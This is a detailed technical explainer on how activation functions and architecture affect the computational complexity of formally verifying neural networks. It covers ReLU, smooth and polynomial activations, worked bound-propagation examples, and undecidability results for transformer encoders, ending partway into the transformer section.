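# How activation functions and architecture determine what can be formally verified about a neural network

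## What it means to verify a neural network, and which parts make it hard

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that a stated property holds for every input in some region, whereas testing checks only the inputs that someone tries. Covering the whole region matters most where a single bad output could do serious harm, as in autonomous driving or medical diagnosis. Training produces the network's weights, so a proof can't follow a programmer's reasoning. But Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that a network carries out a precise sequence of instructions, just as a program does, so it is a possible subject for proof.

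The difficulty of the proof depends heavily on the network's arithmetic, because some operations are harder than others to bound over a whole region of inputs. Designers have some choice among these operations, so it is useful to know which parts of a network block proofs and how much capability the network would lose without them.

### Queries and verifiers

A property must be stated exactly before it can be proved, and many of the properties people care about can't be. For example, nobody has a formula for which images show a dog, and Bollig remarks that if somebody had one, there would probably be no need for the network. A formula can express how a network's outputs relate to its inputs or to each other. Such properties include robustness, where small changes to an image don't change its label; one form of fairness, where two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features get the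 same decision; and the equivalence of a large network and a smaller one meant to replace it.

Suppose we want to verify the robustness of a network that reads a grayscale image of 784 pixels, each a number between 0 and 1, and produces ten scores, one per digit. Its answer is the digit with the highest score. Given an image x⁰ of a seven, which the network labels correctly, and a perturbation radius ε of, say, 0.1, the region is every image x whose pixels each differ from those of x⁰ by at most 0.1. A forbidden output is any list of scores in which another digit scores at least as high as seven. The verification query is whether any input in the region produces a forbidden output. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) define the general query as whether, for a network N and a condition P, there are an input x and an output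 y such that N(x) = y and P(x, y) holds. If they exist, the query is satisfiable and x is a counterexample. If they don't, the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds everywhere in the region.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. A program that always answers "don't know" is sound, though useless. A program that tries a million random images, finds no failure and reports a proof is unsound. A verifier is complete if it always reaches the correct answer, given enough time. Definitions vary between papers. Isac and colleagues call a verifier sound if every answer it gives is right, and complete if it always terminates. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a complete verifier as one that confirms every true property. The definitions agree on which verifiers are both sound and complete.

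Most of the theory treats a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round. A verifier's bounds can therefore be correct for the network's exact output and still not account for the effects of rounding on a particular machine.

### The building blocks

Each layer of a feed-forward network applies an affine map, z = Ax + b, where A is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants, and then passes the result through an activation function. All the difficulty of verification comes from the parts that are not affine. If every activation function were the identity, the whole network would be one affine map, and verification would be trivial because an affine function on a box of inputs takes its largest value at a corner, and the signs of its coefficients determine which corner.

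The table lists the parts of a network that matter for verification. In it, σ is the sigmoid function, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, c is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are constants that the network learns in training.

| Part | Formula | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Affine layer | Ax + b | nothing nonlinear |
| BatchNorm, after training | γ(x − μ)/√(s² + c) + β, with μ and s² constant | nothing nonlinear |
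| ReLU | max(0, z) | a corner |
| Sigmoid | σ(z) = eᶻ/(eᶻ + 1) | a curve |
| tanh | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | a curve |
| GELU | z · Φ(z) | a curve |
| SwiGLU | g · σ(g) · h, with g = Wx and h = Vx, coordinate by coordinate | a curve, and a product of two variables |
| Softmax attention | the sum of aⱼvⱼ over all tokens j, where aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (sum of all exp(sₖ)) and sⱼ = q·kⱼ/√d | products of variables, a curve, a division |
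| LayerNorm | γ(x − m)/√(v + c) + β, with m and v the mean and variance of x's own coordinates | squares, a root, a division |
| RMSNorm | γx/√(r + c), with r the mean of x's squared coordinates | squares, a root, a division |

A transformer, the architecture behind language models, represents a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own vector. Softmax attention multiplies each vector by weight matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. For a given token, the similarity score sⱼ is the dot product of its query with the key of token j, divided by √d, where d is the number of coordinates in each of the two vectors. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values. Bollig distinguishes local activation functions, which act on each coordinate separately, from global ones such as softmax,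 in which every output depends on every input. The normalization layers LayerNorm and RMSNorm are also global.

The simplest of these nonlinearities is a corner, where two straight segments meet. ReLU is one straight line for negative inputs and another for positive ones, so once the sign of z is known, a verifier can replace the neuron with an exact linear expression. Isac and colleagues classify all activation functions made of straight segments as piecewise-linear, and the same method works for each of them, with one case per segment.

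Splitting a neuron's input range into pieces reduces the error of approximating a smooth activation with straight lines, but it can't remove all of the error as a single split does for a ReLU, because no finite set of straight segments reproduces a curve. Over an interval of width 1, a straight line joining the sigmoid's values at the endpoints is off by at most about 0.012, and halving the interval cuts that limit to a quarter. Verifiers do split smooth neurons this way, and *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) reports that case splitting has worked for general activation functions too.

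Products are also hard to verify because linear bounds on them can be loose. If u and v both range over [−1, 1], the tightest linear bounds on u·v that hold over the whole square allow any value from −1 to 1 at u = v = 0, where the product is actually 0. Fixing the sign of u does not make u·v linear, so products have no equivalent of the on/off split used for ReLUs.

Division is usually hard to bound tightly because the numerator and denominator vary together, while simple methods bound them independently. For example, RMSNorm without γ and c maps the vector (t, t) to exactly (1, 1) for every t in [1, 2]. A verifier that separately bounds the numerator and denominator by [1, 2] can conclude only that each output coordinate lies between 0.5 and 2. Softmax has the same problem. For two tokens whose scores each lie in [−1, 1], each weight can range from 0.12 to 0.88. If both tokens' values equal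 1, their weighted average is exactly 1, but bounding the weights separately allows a result as high as 1.76 because it ignores the constraint that the weights sum to one.

BatchNorm and LayerNorm have similar formulas, but after training, BatchNorm uses a fixed mean and variance computed from batches of training data. This makes it an affine operation, which a verifier can merge into the neighboring layer. LayerNorm computes its mean and variance from the vector it is rescaling, so its denominator changes with the input.

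Most current language models combine softmax attention, a gated activation such as SwiGLU, and RMSNorm, so nearly all of their nonlinearity comes from operations in the lower rows of the table.

### A worked example

A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is enough to show how verifiers work. Let x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1], and let

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Suppose the property to prove is that y never exceeds 2.5.

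The method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which passes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron through the network, layer by layer. If the inputs to an affine layer Ax + b have midpoint p and half-width r, the outputs have midpoint Ap + b and half-width |A|r, where |A| is A with each entry replaced by its absolute value. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. In the example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie in [−2, 2], so each ReLU output lies in [0, 2] and y lies in [0, 4]. The upper bound of 4 is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 2.5. The first neuron reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1 and the second only when x₂ = −1, so they can't both reach 2 at once, but the method bounds each neuron separately and ignores that they share x₂.

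Linear bound propagation does keep that record. It bounds each nonlinear operation above and below by linear functions and combines these into a bound on the output in terms of the original inputs. CROWN is the best-known family of such methods. The replacement of the ReLU by linear bounds is an example of a relaxation, meaning a simpler, looser description that contains all the true values. For ReLU on [−2, 2], the upper bound is the straight line from the point (−2, 0) to the point (2, 2), which is z/2 + 1. Together with the two segments of the ReLU itself this line encloses a triangle, hence the name triangle relaxation. Applied to both neurons, it gives

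y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The two x₂ terms have cancelled, and the bound has dropped from 4 to 3.

For the lower bound, the verifier can use any line αz with α between 0 and 1, because such a line never rises above the ReLU. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes α as a parameter for the verifier to optimize. The choice of α can change the bound a good deal. Setting α = 0 for both neurons gives a lower bound of 0 on y, which is its true minimum, while setting α = 1 for both gives 2x₁, which can be as low as −2.

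A bound of 3 still doesn't settle whether y can exceed 2.5. The relaxed network reaches 3 at x₁ = 1, but the real network gives y = 2 there for every x₂, so this apparent counterexample is a false alarm. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes a standard tradeoff in which methods that encode the network exactly are sound and complete but cannot handle large networks, while relaxations are fast and sound but raise false alarms.

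Branch and bound combines the two. When a bound is too loose, the verifier splits the query into cases, bounds each case, and splits again where it must. In the example each neuron is either on (its input is positive, and ReLU passes it through) or off (its output is zero), which makes four cases:

- With both neurons on, y = 2x₁, which is at most 2.
- With only the first on, y = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.
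- With only the second on, y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 2.
- With both off, y = 0.

So the exact maximum is 2, and the property holds.

In practice, the verifier does not need to check every case. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) states the algorithm in terms of a margin, a number that is positive when the relaxed output already satisfies the property. In the example, the margin before any split is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. The verifier then splits on the first neuron only and keeps the triangle for the second. If the first neuron is off, y is at most (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which is at most 2, so the margin is +0.5 and this branch needs no further split. If the first neuron is on, the bound is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which still reaches 3, so the verifier splits this branch on the second neuron and finishes both halves. This proves the property with three final cases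 instead of four.

On a real network, verification is feasible only if such early stops save enough work. A neuron needs splitting only if its input can be either negative or positive within the region, in which case it is called unstable or undecided. Each split turns one case into two, so s undecided neurons can produce 2ˢ cases. Thirty can produce more than a billion, and three hundred more than 10⁹⁰. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the worst-case running time of a complete verifier as 2ˢ times that of one round of bound propagation. A tighter relaxation can reduce the number of cases, but according to the same paper, the tightness usually comes from extra constraints, which make every case slower to bound. Much of the skill in designing a verifier is therefore in choosing which neuron to split next.

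The number of undecided neurons depends on the region as well as the network. If the region in the example is reduced to x₁ in [0.5, 1] and x₂ in [−0.25, 0.25], both sums lie in [0.25, 1.25]. Both neurons are then always on, y equals 2x₁ exactly, and no neuron needs to be split. This is one reason verifiers do well at small perturbation radii and then fail rather suddenly as the radius grows.

### What the complexity classes mean

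The doubling might be a flaw of branch and bound, or it might be inherent in the problem. Complexity theory addresses this question by sorting problems into classes according to the time or memory they require as the input grows. For a verification query, the input is the description of the network and the property.

Verifying ReLU networks is an NP-complete problem. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which is at most about nᵏ steps for inputs of size n and some constant k. NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. The usual example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses. Whether P equals NP was still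 an open question on December 3, 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*. Most researchers expect that P and NP differ. If they do, no algorithm solves every instance of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

Membership in NP guarantees a proof that is quick to check only when a counterexample exists. The counterexample is a single input, and running the network on it once is enough to check it. A proof that no counterexample exists has to cover the whole region, and branch and bound produces it as a tree of cases, which may be enormous.

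Older papers often make the stronger claim that NP-complete problems need exponential time, which is now known to be false for 3-SAT. OpenAI and then Anthropic published algorithms in October 2026 that solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time, refuting a conjecture from 1999, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The algorithms are of no practical use for verification for now. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow adds that the method brings no improvement for NP problems that grow too much when translated into 3-SAT.

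Some networks are even harder to verify. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes all of NP, because an algorithm can try candidate solutions one at a time and reuse the same memory.

NEXPTIME is the exponential-time version of NP. Every "yes" answer has a certificate that an algorithm can check in exponential time. The certificate may be exponentially long; for instance, it may be an input text far longer than the description of the network that processes it.

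EXPSPACE allows exponential memory and contains all the other classes named here. As with NP, the complete problems of each class are its hardest. Theorists have proved that the complete problems for NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE have no polynomial-time algorithm, so their hardness does not depend on whether P equals NP.

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm answers every instance correctly, even with unlimited time and memory. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. If verification is undecidable for some type of network, no verifier for that type can be both sound and complete.

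These classes describe the worst case over a family of networks and properties, and a given trained network may be much easier to verify. A network with ten thousand ReLU neurons, of which twelve are undecided, has at most 4,096 cases, which a laptop can check. Fortnow makes the general point in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that P and NP could differ while solvers still work well on the problems people care about. In an earlier post, *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), he calls NP-completeness a starting point for trying other approaches, whereas textbooks once treated it as a reason to give up.

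## Complexity theorems for ReLU, polynomial and smooth activations

For a feedforward network whose only activation is the identity, every query reduces to linear programming, the task of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, which takes polynomial time. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) proves this for the verification query, robustness and the equivalence of two networks. How much harder the problem gets with a nonlinear activation depends on the function and on whether the verifier has to be exact.

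### ReLU networks

Each ReLU neuron is linear once we know whether it is on or off. For a guessed state of every neuron, the conditions on the neurons' inputs and outputs and the inequalities that describe the input region and the forbidden outputs form a single linear program. This program has a solution exactly when some counterexample produces the guessed on/off pattern. An algorithm can therefore check a guess in polynomial time, which puts the verification of ReLU networks in NP.

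Katz and colleagues announced in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, and later papers usually cite them for it. To prove membership in NP, they guessed the counterexample itself rather than the activation pattern. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out a gap in this proof. The inputs are real numbers, and Katz and colleagues did not show that some counterexample has polynomial length whenever one exists. Guessing the pattern fills the gap, because fixing the pattern leaves a linear program with rational coefficients, and any such program that is solvable has a solution of polynomial length. The same argument works for every piecewise-linear activation if we guess one linear segment for each neuron. It also shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, by trying every pattern.

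To show that the problem is also NP-hard, Sälzer and Lange turn any 3-SAT formula into a network. Each logical variable becomes an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The network also accepts values in between, which stand for nothing, so it has to penalize them. Two ReLU neurons are enough for that, because

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) = |x − ½|,

which on this interval reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and at 1. Each clause gets one further neuron. For "X₁ or not X₂ or X₃" it is ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃), which equals 1 if all three parts are false and 0 if at least one is true. The output y is the sum of the terms |xᵢ − ½| minus the sum of the clause neurons. With n variables, y can never exceed n/2, and it equals n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. A verifier that can tell whether y reaches n/2 can therefore tell whether the formula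 has a solution.

Their example formula is (X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃). It has four variables and three clauses, so the network has eleven ReLU neurons. The query is whether y can reach 2. The input (0, 1, 0, 1) satisfies every clause and gives y = 2. The input (0, 0, 0, 0) violates the first clause and gives y = 1, and the midpoint of the box gives y = 0.

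The original proof by Katz and colleagues had a flaw here too. It used a similar component meant to let through only inputs close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange show that it lets through everything between 0 and 1. The theorem is still true, even for very simple networks. The network just described has one hidden layer and one output. In another construction, Sälzer and Lange use only one negative number, one positive number and zero for all the weights and biases.

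Simplifying the property doesn't make verification much easier either. Isac and colleagues show how to move a property built from linear inequalities with "and" and "not" into the network itself by adding a few neurons for each connective. For instance, −ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b) is at least 0 exactly when both a and b are. Verification then only has to determine whether a single output can reach 0.

Properties more complicated than a verification query are at least decidable. Bollig translates ReLU networks into linear real arithmetic, a logic of linear inequalities with "for all" and "there exists" that has a known decision algorithm. The algorithm can decide, for example, whether every possible output has an input that produces it.

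### Narrow networks and repeated networks

The 3-SAT network is shallow and can be very wide. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that verification is also NP-complete for deep ReLU networks with at most four neurons in each hidden layer. Verification takes polynomial time at width 1, and its complexity at width 2 is open. They conclude that verification gets harder with depth and not with width, but this does not hold in general, since Sälzer and Lange proved NP-hardness with a single hidden layer. Limiting only the width or only the depth leaves the problem hard. Limiting both caps the number of neurons, which brings back the easy case.

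Their proof also has a consequence for networks that run repeatedly on their own output, as a controller does. They build a width-4 network that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. The network stores the tape in the base-4 digits of numbers between 0 and 1. A 0 on the tape becomes the digit 1 and a 1 becomes the digit 3, so a tape that starts with 0, 1 becomes a number that starts with 0.13 in base 4. Numbers with first digit 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and those with first digit 3 lie between ¾ and 1. The gap between these ranges lets a continuous function such as a ReLU network read the digit reliably. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting the digit moves the tape along by one cell.

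A verification query covers a whole box of inputs, though, and almost all numbers in the box contain digits the encoding doesn't use, so they encode no tape. Any continuous function that maps every number in the box to a valid tape must map them all to the same one. The network therefore uses its fourth number to flag invalid digits. This number becomes positive as soon as the simulation reads one and never returns to zero, and the query is restricted to runs in which it is still zero.

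How hard the query is then depends on how long the network may run:

- If the description of the query has to be at least as long as the number of steps, verification is NP-complete.
- If the query gives the step limit as an ordinary number, so that 31 digits can stand for 10³⁰ steps, verification is NEXPTIME-complete.
- Without a limit it is undecidable, because a verifier would solve the halting problem.

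*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) already contained a similar undecidability result for ReLU controllers with whole-number weights and a single starting point. Both results depend on unlimited precision. A standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, enough for 26 base-4 digits of tape. On real hardware the network has finitely many possible states, so its run must eventually repeat, and the question is decidable in principle.

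### Polynomial activations

Suppose each neuron squares its input instead of applying a ReLU. The network can then multiply, because

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2,

which takes three squaring neurons and an affine layer. With sums and products it can compute any polynomial, and a verification query can ask whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in real numbers. That problem is called the existential theory of the reals. The problems that reduce to it in polynomial time make up the class ∃R, which contains NP and lies within PSPACE. Most researchers expect it to be strictly larger than NP.

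*Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2023) proves that verification is ∃R-complete for every nonlinear polynomial activation. The result includes higher powers because, for a polynomial p, the difference p(x + 1) − p(x) has a degree one lower than p, so repeated differences eventually produce a square.

The proof that worked for ReLU fails here because a squaring neuron has no finite list of linear cases to guess from, and because there may be no short counterexample. If a network computes x² and the forbidden output is 2, the only counterexamples are √2 and −√2, which are irrational and so cannot be written exactly with finitely many digits. Even integer values can become too long to write out, since starting from 2 and squaring thirty times gives a number with more than a billion binary digits.

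The difficulty comes from multiplying two unknown quantities, which can happen even without a nonlinear activation. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers networks whose weights are known only to within some tolerance. Verifying them is ∃R-complete even when every activation is the identity, because an uncertain weight multiplies an uncertain value. Training also multiplies unknowns, since the weights are not yet known. According to *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR*, training ReLU networks is ∃R-complete, so in the worst case finding the weights is probably harder than verifying the trained network. Exact verification is also ∃R-hard for layers that multiply two affine functions of the input, as the simplest gated activations do, because these layers compute a square when the two functions are equal.

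### Sigmoid, tanh and Tarski's problem

It is unclear whether a complete verifier can exist for sigmoid and tanh networks. Isac and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no algorithm that always terminates with the correct answer for networks with smooth activations. They connect the question to a problem that the logician Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. An algorithm can decide the truth of any statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparison, "for all" and "there exists", such as "for every x there is a y with y³ = x". Tarski asked whether such an algorithm still exists if the statements may also use the exponential function eˣ.

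The sigmoid equation y = σ(x) is equivalent to (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ, and tanh has a similar translation. Any query about a sigmoid or tanh network can therefore be written as a statement about real arithmetic with exponentiation. Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide all such statements, and one that did would be a sound and complete verifier for these networks.

For the other half, Isac and colleagues start from a complete verifier and use it to solve Tarski's problem. They have to build multiplication and the exponential function out of activations, and for this they need a fourth one besides ReLU, sigmoid and tanh: NLReLU, defined as ln(ReLU(x) + 1). The first step is to get the logarithm. For x above 1, ln x is simply NLReLU(x − 1). For x between 0 and 1 they use the identity

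ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x).

A query can express the inverse of a function σ without any additional functions, by introducing a variable y and requiring σ(y) = x. Logarithms then make multiplication expressible, since for positive numbers ab = c exactly when ln a + ln b = ln c, and negative numbers need only a few extra cases. The exponential function is also expressible, as the inverse of the logarithm.

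A verification query uses only "there exists", while Tarski's statements can mix it with "for all". To handle this difference, Isac and colleagues rely on a theorem by the logicians Macintyre and Wilkie, which implies that an algorithm for purely existential statements about the function exp(1/(1 + x²)) would be enough to decide Tarski's statements.

The equivalence covers networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU together. NLReLU is rarely used, but without it only the simple direction is established, that verification is decidable if Tarski's problem is. So a complete verifier for ordinary sigmoid and tanh networks might exist even if Tarski's problem is undecidable. Isac and colleagues say their next goal is to remove NLReLU. They also report an earlier proof that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer.

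For the sigmoid alone, the proven lower bound is much weaker. Wurm proved in 2023 that verification is NP-hard for any nonlinear activation f that is continuous on some interval, if the network may also contain identity neurons. The proof uses the function f(x) + f(1 − x) − f(0) − f(1), which, after rescaling, is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 but not at x = ½. For the sigmoid, its value at ½ is only about 0.014, but in exact arithmetic any nonzero value is enough. Requiring the function to be zero therefore allows 0 and 1 but excludes ½, which linear inequalities cannot do. Wurm also proves ∃R-hardness for the exponential function and for some sigmoid-shaped functions such as arctan, but leaves open whether it holds for the sigmoid itself.

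The theorem's set of activations does not include GELU, and neither half of the proof extends to it. GELU's formula, z·Φ(z), contains the normal distribution function, an integral that no combination of arithmetic and exponentials expresses exactly. But Swish, z·σ(z), can be written with exponentials, as the sigmoid can, and so can the common tanh approximation of GELU if its constants are ordinary decimals. An algorithm for Tarski's problem would therefore also verify networks that use Swish or this approximation.

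In 1996, Macintyre and Wilkie gave an answer to Tarski's problem that depends on Schanuel's conjecture, from the 1960s. The difficulty is deciding whether a value is exactly 0. Suppose a network must never output exactly 0, and its output at some point begins 0.000…. An algorithm can compute more digits, and if the value is not 0, a nonzero digit will eventually appear. If it is exactly 0, the search never ends. Under Schanuel's conjecture, such equalities hold only for algebraic reasons. More precisely, if k complex numbers β₁, …, βₖ are linearly independent over the rational numbers, then among these numbers and their exponentials there are k that satisfy no common polynomial equation with rational coefficients. It would follow that no such equation relates ln 2, ln 3 and ln 5.

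If Schanuel's conjecture is true, Macintyre and Wilkie's algorithm decides every statement of the kind Tarski asked about. Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues stress in *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture* that the algorithm needs the conjecture only to guarantee that it stops, and that any answer it gives is correct either way. Sigmoid and tanh networks therefore have a sound verifier, which is also complete if the conjecture holds. Macintyre and Wilkie also found a weaker hypothesis that is true exactly when Tarski's problem is decidable. Roughly, the hypothesis is that one can compute how close to zero certain expressions can come without being zero.

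According to Karimov and colleagues, number theorists consider Schanuel's conjecture very likely true but extremely hard to prove. Both the conjecture and Tarski's problem appear to remain open as of early December 2026. A proof would matter more to logicians than to people who build verifiers, because decidability alone sets no useful limit on running time.

### Allowing a small error

The difference between activations nearly disappears when the verifier is allowed to be slightly imprecise. In δ-robust verification, as Bournez and colleagues define it, the verifier must report a problem if some output comes within δ of the forbidden set, and must report that there is none if every output stays more than 2δ away. In between, either answer is acceptable. The verifier is still sound, because it can report no problem only if no output is within δ of the forbidden set. It may, however, raise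 a false alarm when outputs pass close to that set.

Bournez and colleagues prove that δ-robust verification is NP-complete at width 6 for every activation that meets some mild conditions. The activation must be continuous and not a polynomial, it must be smooth near some point where its slope is nonzero, and a computer must be able to evaluate it efficiently and bound how steep it is. ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, GELU, Swish and ELU all qualify. Softmax attention does not, so its complexity has to be studied separately. Isac and colleagues had already cited an NP-completeness result for approximate verification with activations of bounded steepness, so Bournez and colleagues mainly add the narrow width and the explicit construction.

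| Activation | Exact verification | δ-robust verification |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| ReLU | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Nonlinear polynomials | ∃R-complete | not covered by the theorem |
| Sigmoid, tanh, Swish | NP-hard; decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds | NP-complete |
| GELU (exact form) | NP-hard; outside the equivalence with Tarski's problem | NP-complete |

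The complexity of verifying networks with smooth activations drops to the level of ReLU because the tolerance removes the need to recognize exact equality, which could require an endless search for a nonzero digit. An algorithm can guess an input, compute the output to within δ/4 and check whether the result lies within 1.5δ of the forbidden set. Each layer may magnify rounding errors, but only by a limited factor, so a moderate number of extra digits per layer compensates.

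They don't drop any lower because smooth activations can approximate ReLU. The function z·σ(100z), a rescaled Swish, differs from ReLU by less than 0.003 everywhere. Smooth activations can also approximate the identity, since any smooth curve looks straight from close up. For example, tanh(0.01x)/0.01 differs from x by less than 0.00004 for x between 0 and 1. Bournez and colleagues use four neurons to carry the four numbers of their ReLU network from layer to layer and two more to approximate the ReLU, for a width of 6. A ReLU network that encodes a hard problem therefore has a smooth counterpart that encodes the same problem, with an error too small to matter.

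For width-4 ReLU networks with outputs between 0 and 1, Bournez and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to approximate the worst-case output to within any fixed error below ¼. The result carries over to smooth activations at width 6. Interval bound propagation and the CROWN methods run in polynomial time, so unless P equals NP, their bounds must be off by almost a quarter of the output range on some small-width networks.

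### Networks with rounded numbers

Quantized networks store each value in a few bits. According to Isac and colleagues, Henzinger and colleagues proved in 2021 that verifying these networks exactly as implemented is PSPACE-hard when the property may refer to individual bits. This appears harder than verifying ReLU networks on real numbers, which is NP-complete, even though quantized values have finite precision.

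The result probably matters less for ordinary quantized networks than it seems. In an 8-bit network every counterexample is short, so this verification problem is in NP if the property can be checked quickly for a given input and output. Unless NP equals PSPACE, the extra difficulty arises only for queries that are short to write but take long to check. For example, a query could state the number of bits per value as an ordinary number, so that seven digits specify millions of bits.

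### What the theorems leave open about trained networks

The networks in these proofs were constructed to encode formulas and Turing machines rather than trained, and the queries are worst-case. In the example with eleven neurons, the input region is the entire box, and all eleven neurons are undecided. A trained network may have few undecided neurons at a small perturbation radius, and then the easy case of Sälzer and Lange applies regardless of the network's size. Bournez and colleagues say that their analysis alone does not explain how verifiers perform on trained networks, and they suggest studying how complexity depends on the number of undecided neurons.

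The complexity class is also a poor guide to how long an actual proof will take. Verification with a tolerance is NP-complete for both ReLU and sigmoid networks, but two straight segments represent a ReLU exactly, while approximating the sigmoid to within one millionth over an interval of width 1 takes on the order of a hundred equal segments, based on the error bound of 0.012 for a single segment. A reduction that uses that many segments for every neuron can still run in polynomial time, but the extra segments could make the proof infeasible in practice.

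The theorems give some indication of why the hardest networks are hard to verify. The Turing-machine network multiplies a number by 4 each time it moves the tape, which exposes ever finer digits of the input. A network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which never increases the distance between two inputs, can't do this. Bournez and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that verifying repeated networks under this constraint is no longer NEXPTIME-hard or undecidable. The constraint applies to both the weights and the activation function, so a designer could impose it on a ReLU network or a smooth one.

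## Complexity theorems for transformers and other sequence models

Most of the networks discussed so far take a fixed number of inputs. A language model takes texts of any length, so a property of it may have to hold for infinitely many texts. Theorists usually study this with models that accept or reject each text, as a spam filter does. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether a given model accepts any text at all. Some papers call it the emptiness problem, because it amounts to deciding whether the set of accepted texts is empty.

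*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) gives an example of how a safety property reduces to this problem. Suppose a transformer should accept a file only if a value immediately follows every key. To search for a counterexample, we can add a component that detects keys without a value immediately after them, and let the combined model accept a file only if the original accepts it and the component finds such a key. The property holds exactly when the combined model accepts nothing. If satisfiability is hard for some type of model, verifying properties like this one is therefore hard too.

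The theorems cover encoders, which process a whole text and classify it. They exclude models that generate text and take it back as input, because such models can simulate any computer program, which makes almost every question about them undecidable.

### Hard attention and tilings

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange first prove that satisfiability is undecidable for transformer encoders with a form of hard attention that divides all the weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens. In these encoders, each token carries its position i and the sum 1 + 2 + … + i, and the attention scores may pass through a small ReLU network.

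The proof uses a tiling problem. The problem consists of a finite set of tile types, rules for which tiles may lie side by side or one above the other, and a required first and last tile. The question is whether some triangle of tiles, with rows of 1, 2, 3 and so on, obeys the rules. No algorithm can decide this, because the rows can represent the tape of a Turing machine at successive steps, with the vertical rules ensuring that each row follows from the one before. A valid triangle then exists only if the machine halts.

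A text can list the tiles row by row, with one token per tile. The encoder accepts exactly the texts that spell out a valid triangle, and it needs four layers to check them:

- The first two layers work out each tile's row and column from its position in the text. Counting rows and columns from 0, the fifth token is in row 2, column 1.
- The third layer has three attention heads. One looks at the previous token and one at the next. The third looks at the tile in the same column of the next row, which for a tile in row i comes i + 1 tokens later. From the fifth token, that is the eighth. A ReLU network then checks the rules.
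- The fourth layer collects the results at the last token.

The ReLU network in the scores lets a head attend to a computed position. For a token to attend to position f, the head takes the dot product of (f, 1) and (1, −j), which is f − j. Two ReLU neurons turn this into −|f − j|, which is highest at j = f.

The numbers in this construction grow only polynomially with the length of the text, so the bits needed to store each one grow logarithmically. A text of a million tokens needs about twice as many bits per value as a text of a thousand. The problem therefore remains undecidable at logarithmic precision, which theorists often assume as a more realistic setting. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange left open whether softmax attention is enough.

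### Averaging over a text

*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves undecidability for softmax transformers with two attention layers and no information about token positions. All similarity scores in the construction are equal, so the exponentials cancel and softmax averages over the tokens. The result is therefore unrelated to Tarski's exponential function problem.

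Averaging lets a transformer multiply counts. Suppose a text has six tokens: three a's, two b's and an end marker. If each a contributes 1 and every other token 0, the average is y = 3/6. In the next layer, each position computes ReLU(y − (1 − u)), where u is 1 for a b and 0 otherwise. This gives y at the two b's and 0 elsewhere, so the new average is 2 · (3/6)/6 = 6/36, which is the number of a's times the number of b's, divided by the square of the text length. Each further layer can multiply by one more count.

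A transformer can accept exactly those texts whose token counts solve a given polynomial equation. Deciding satisfiability, meaning whether the transformer accepts any text, then requires deciding whether the equation has a solution in whole numbers. This is Hilbert's tenth problem, which Matiyasevich proved no algorithm can solve. Two layers suffice because one can rewrite any polynomial equation as a system of quadratic ones, but the theorem fails with one layer.

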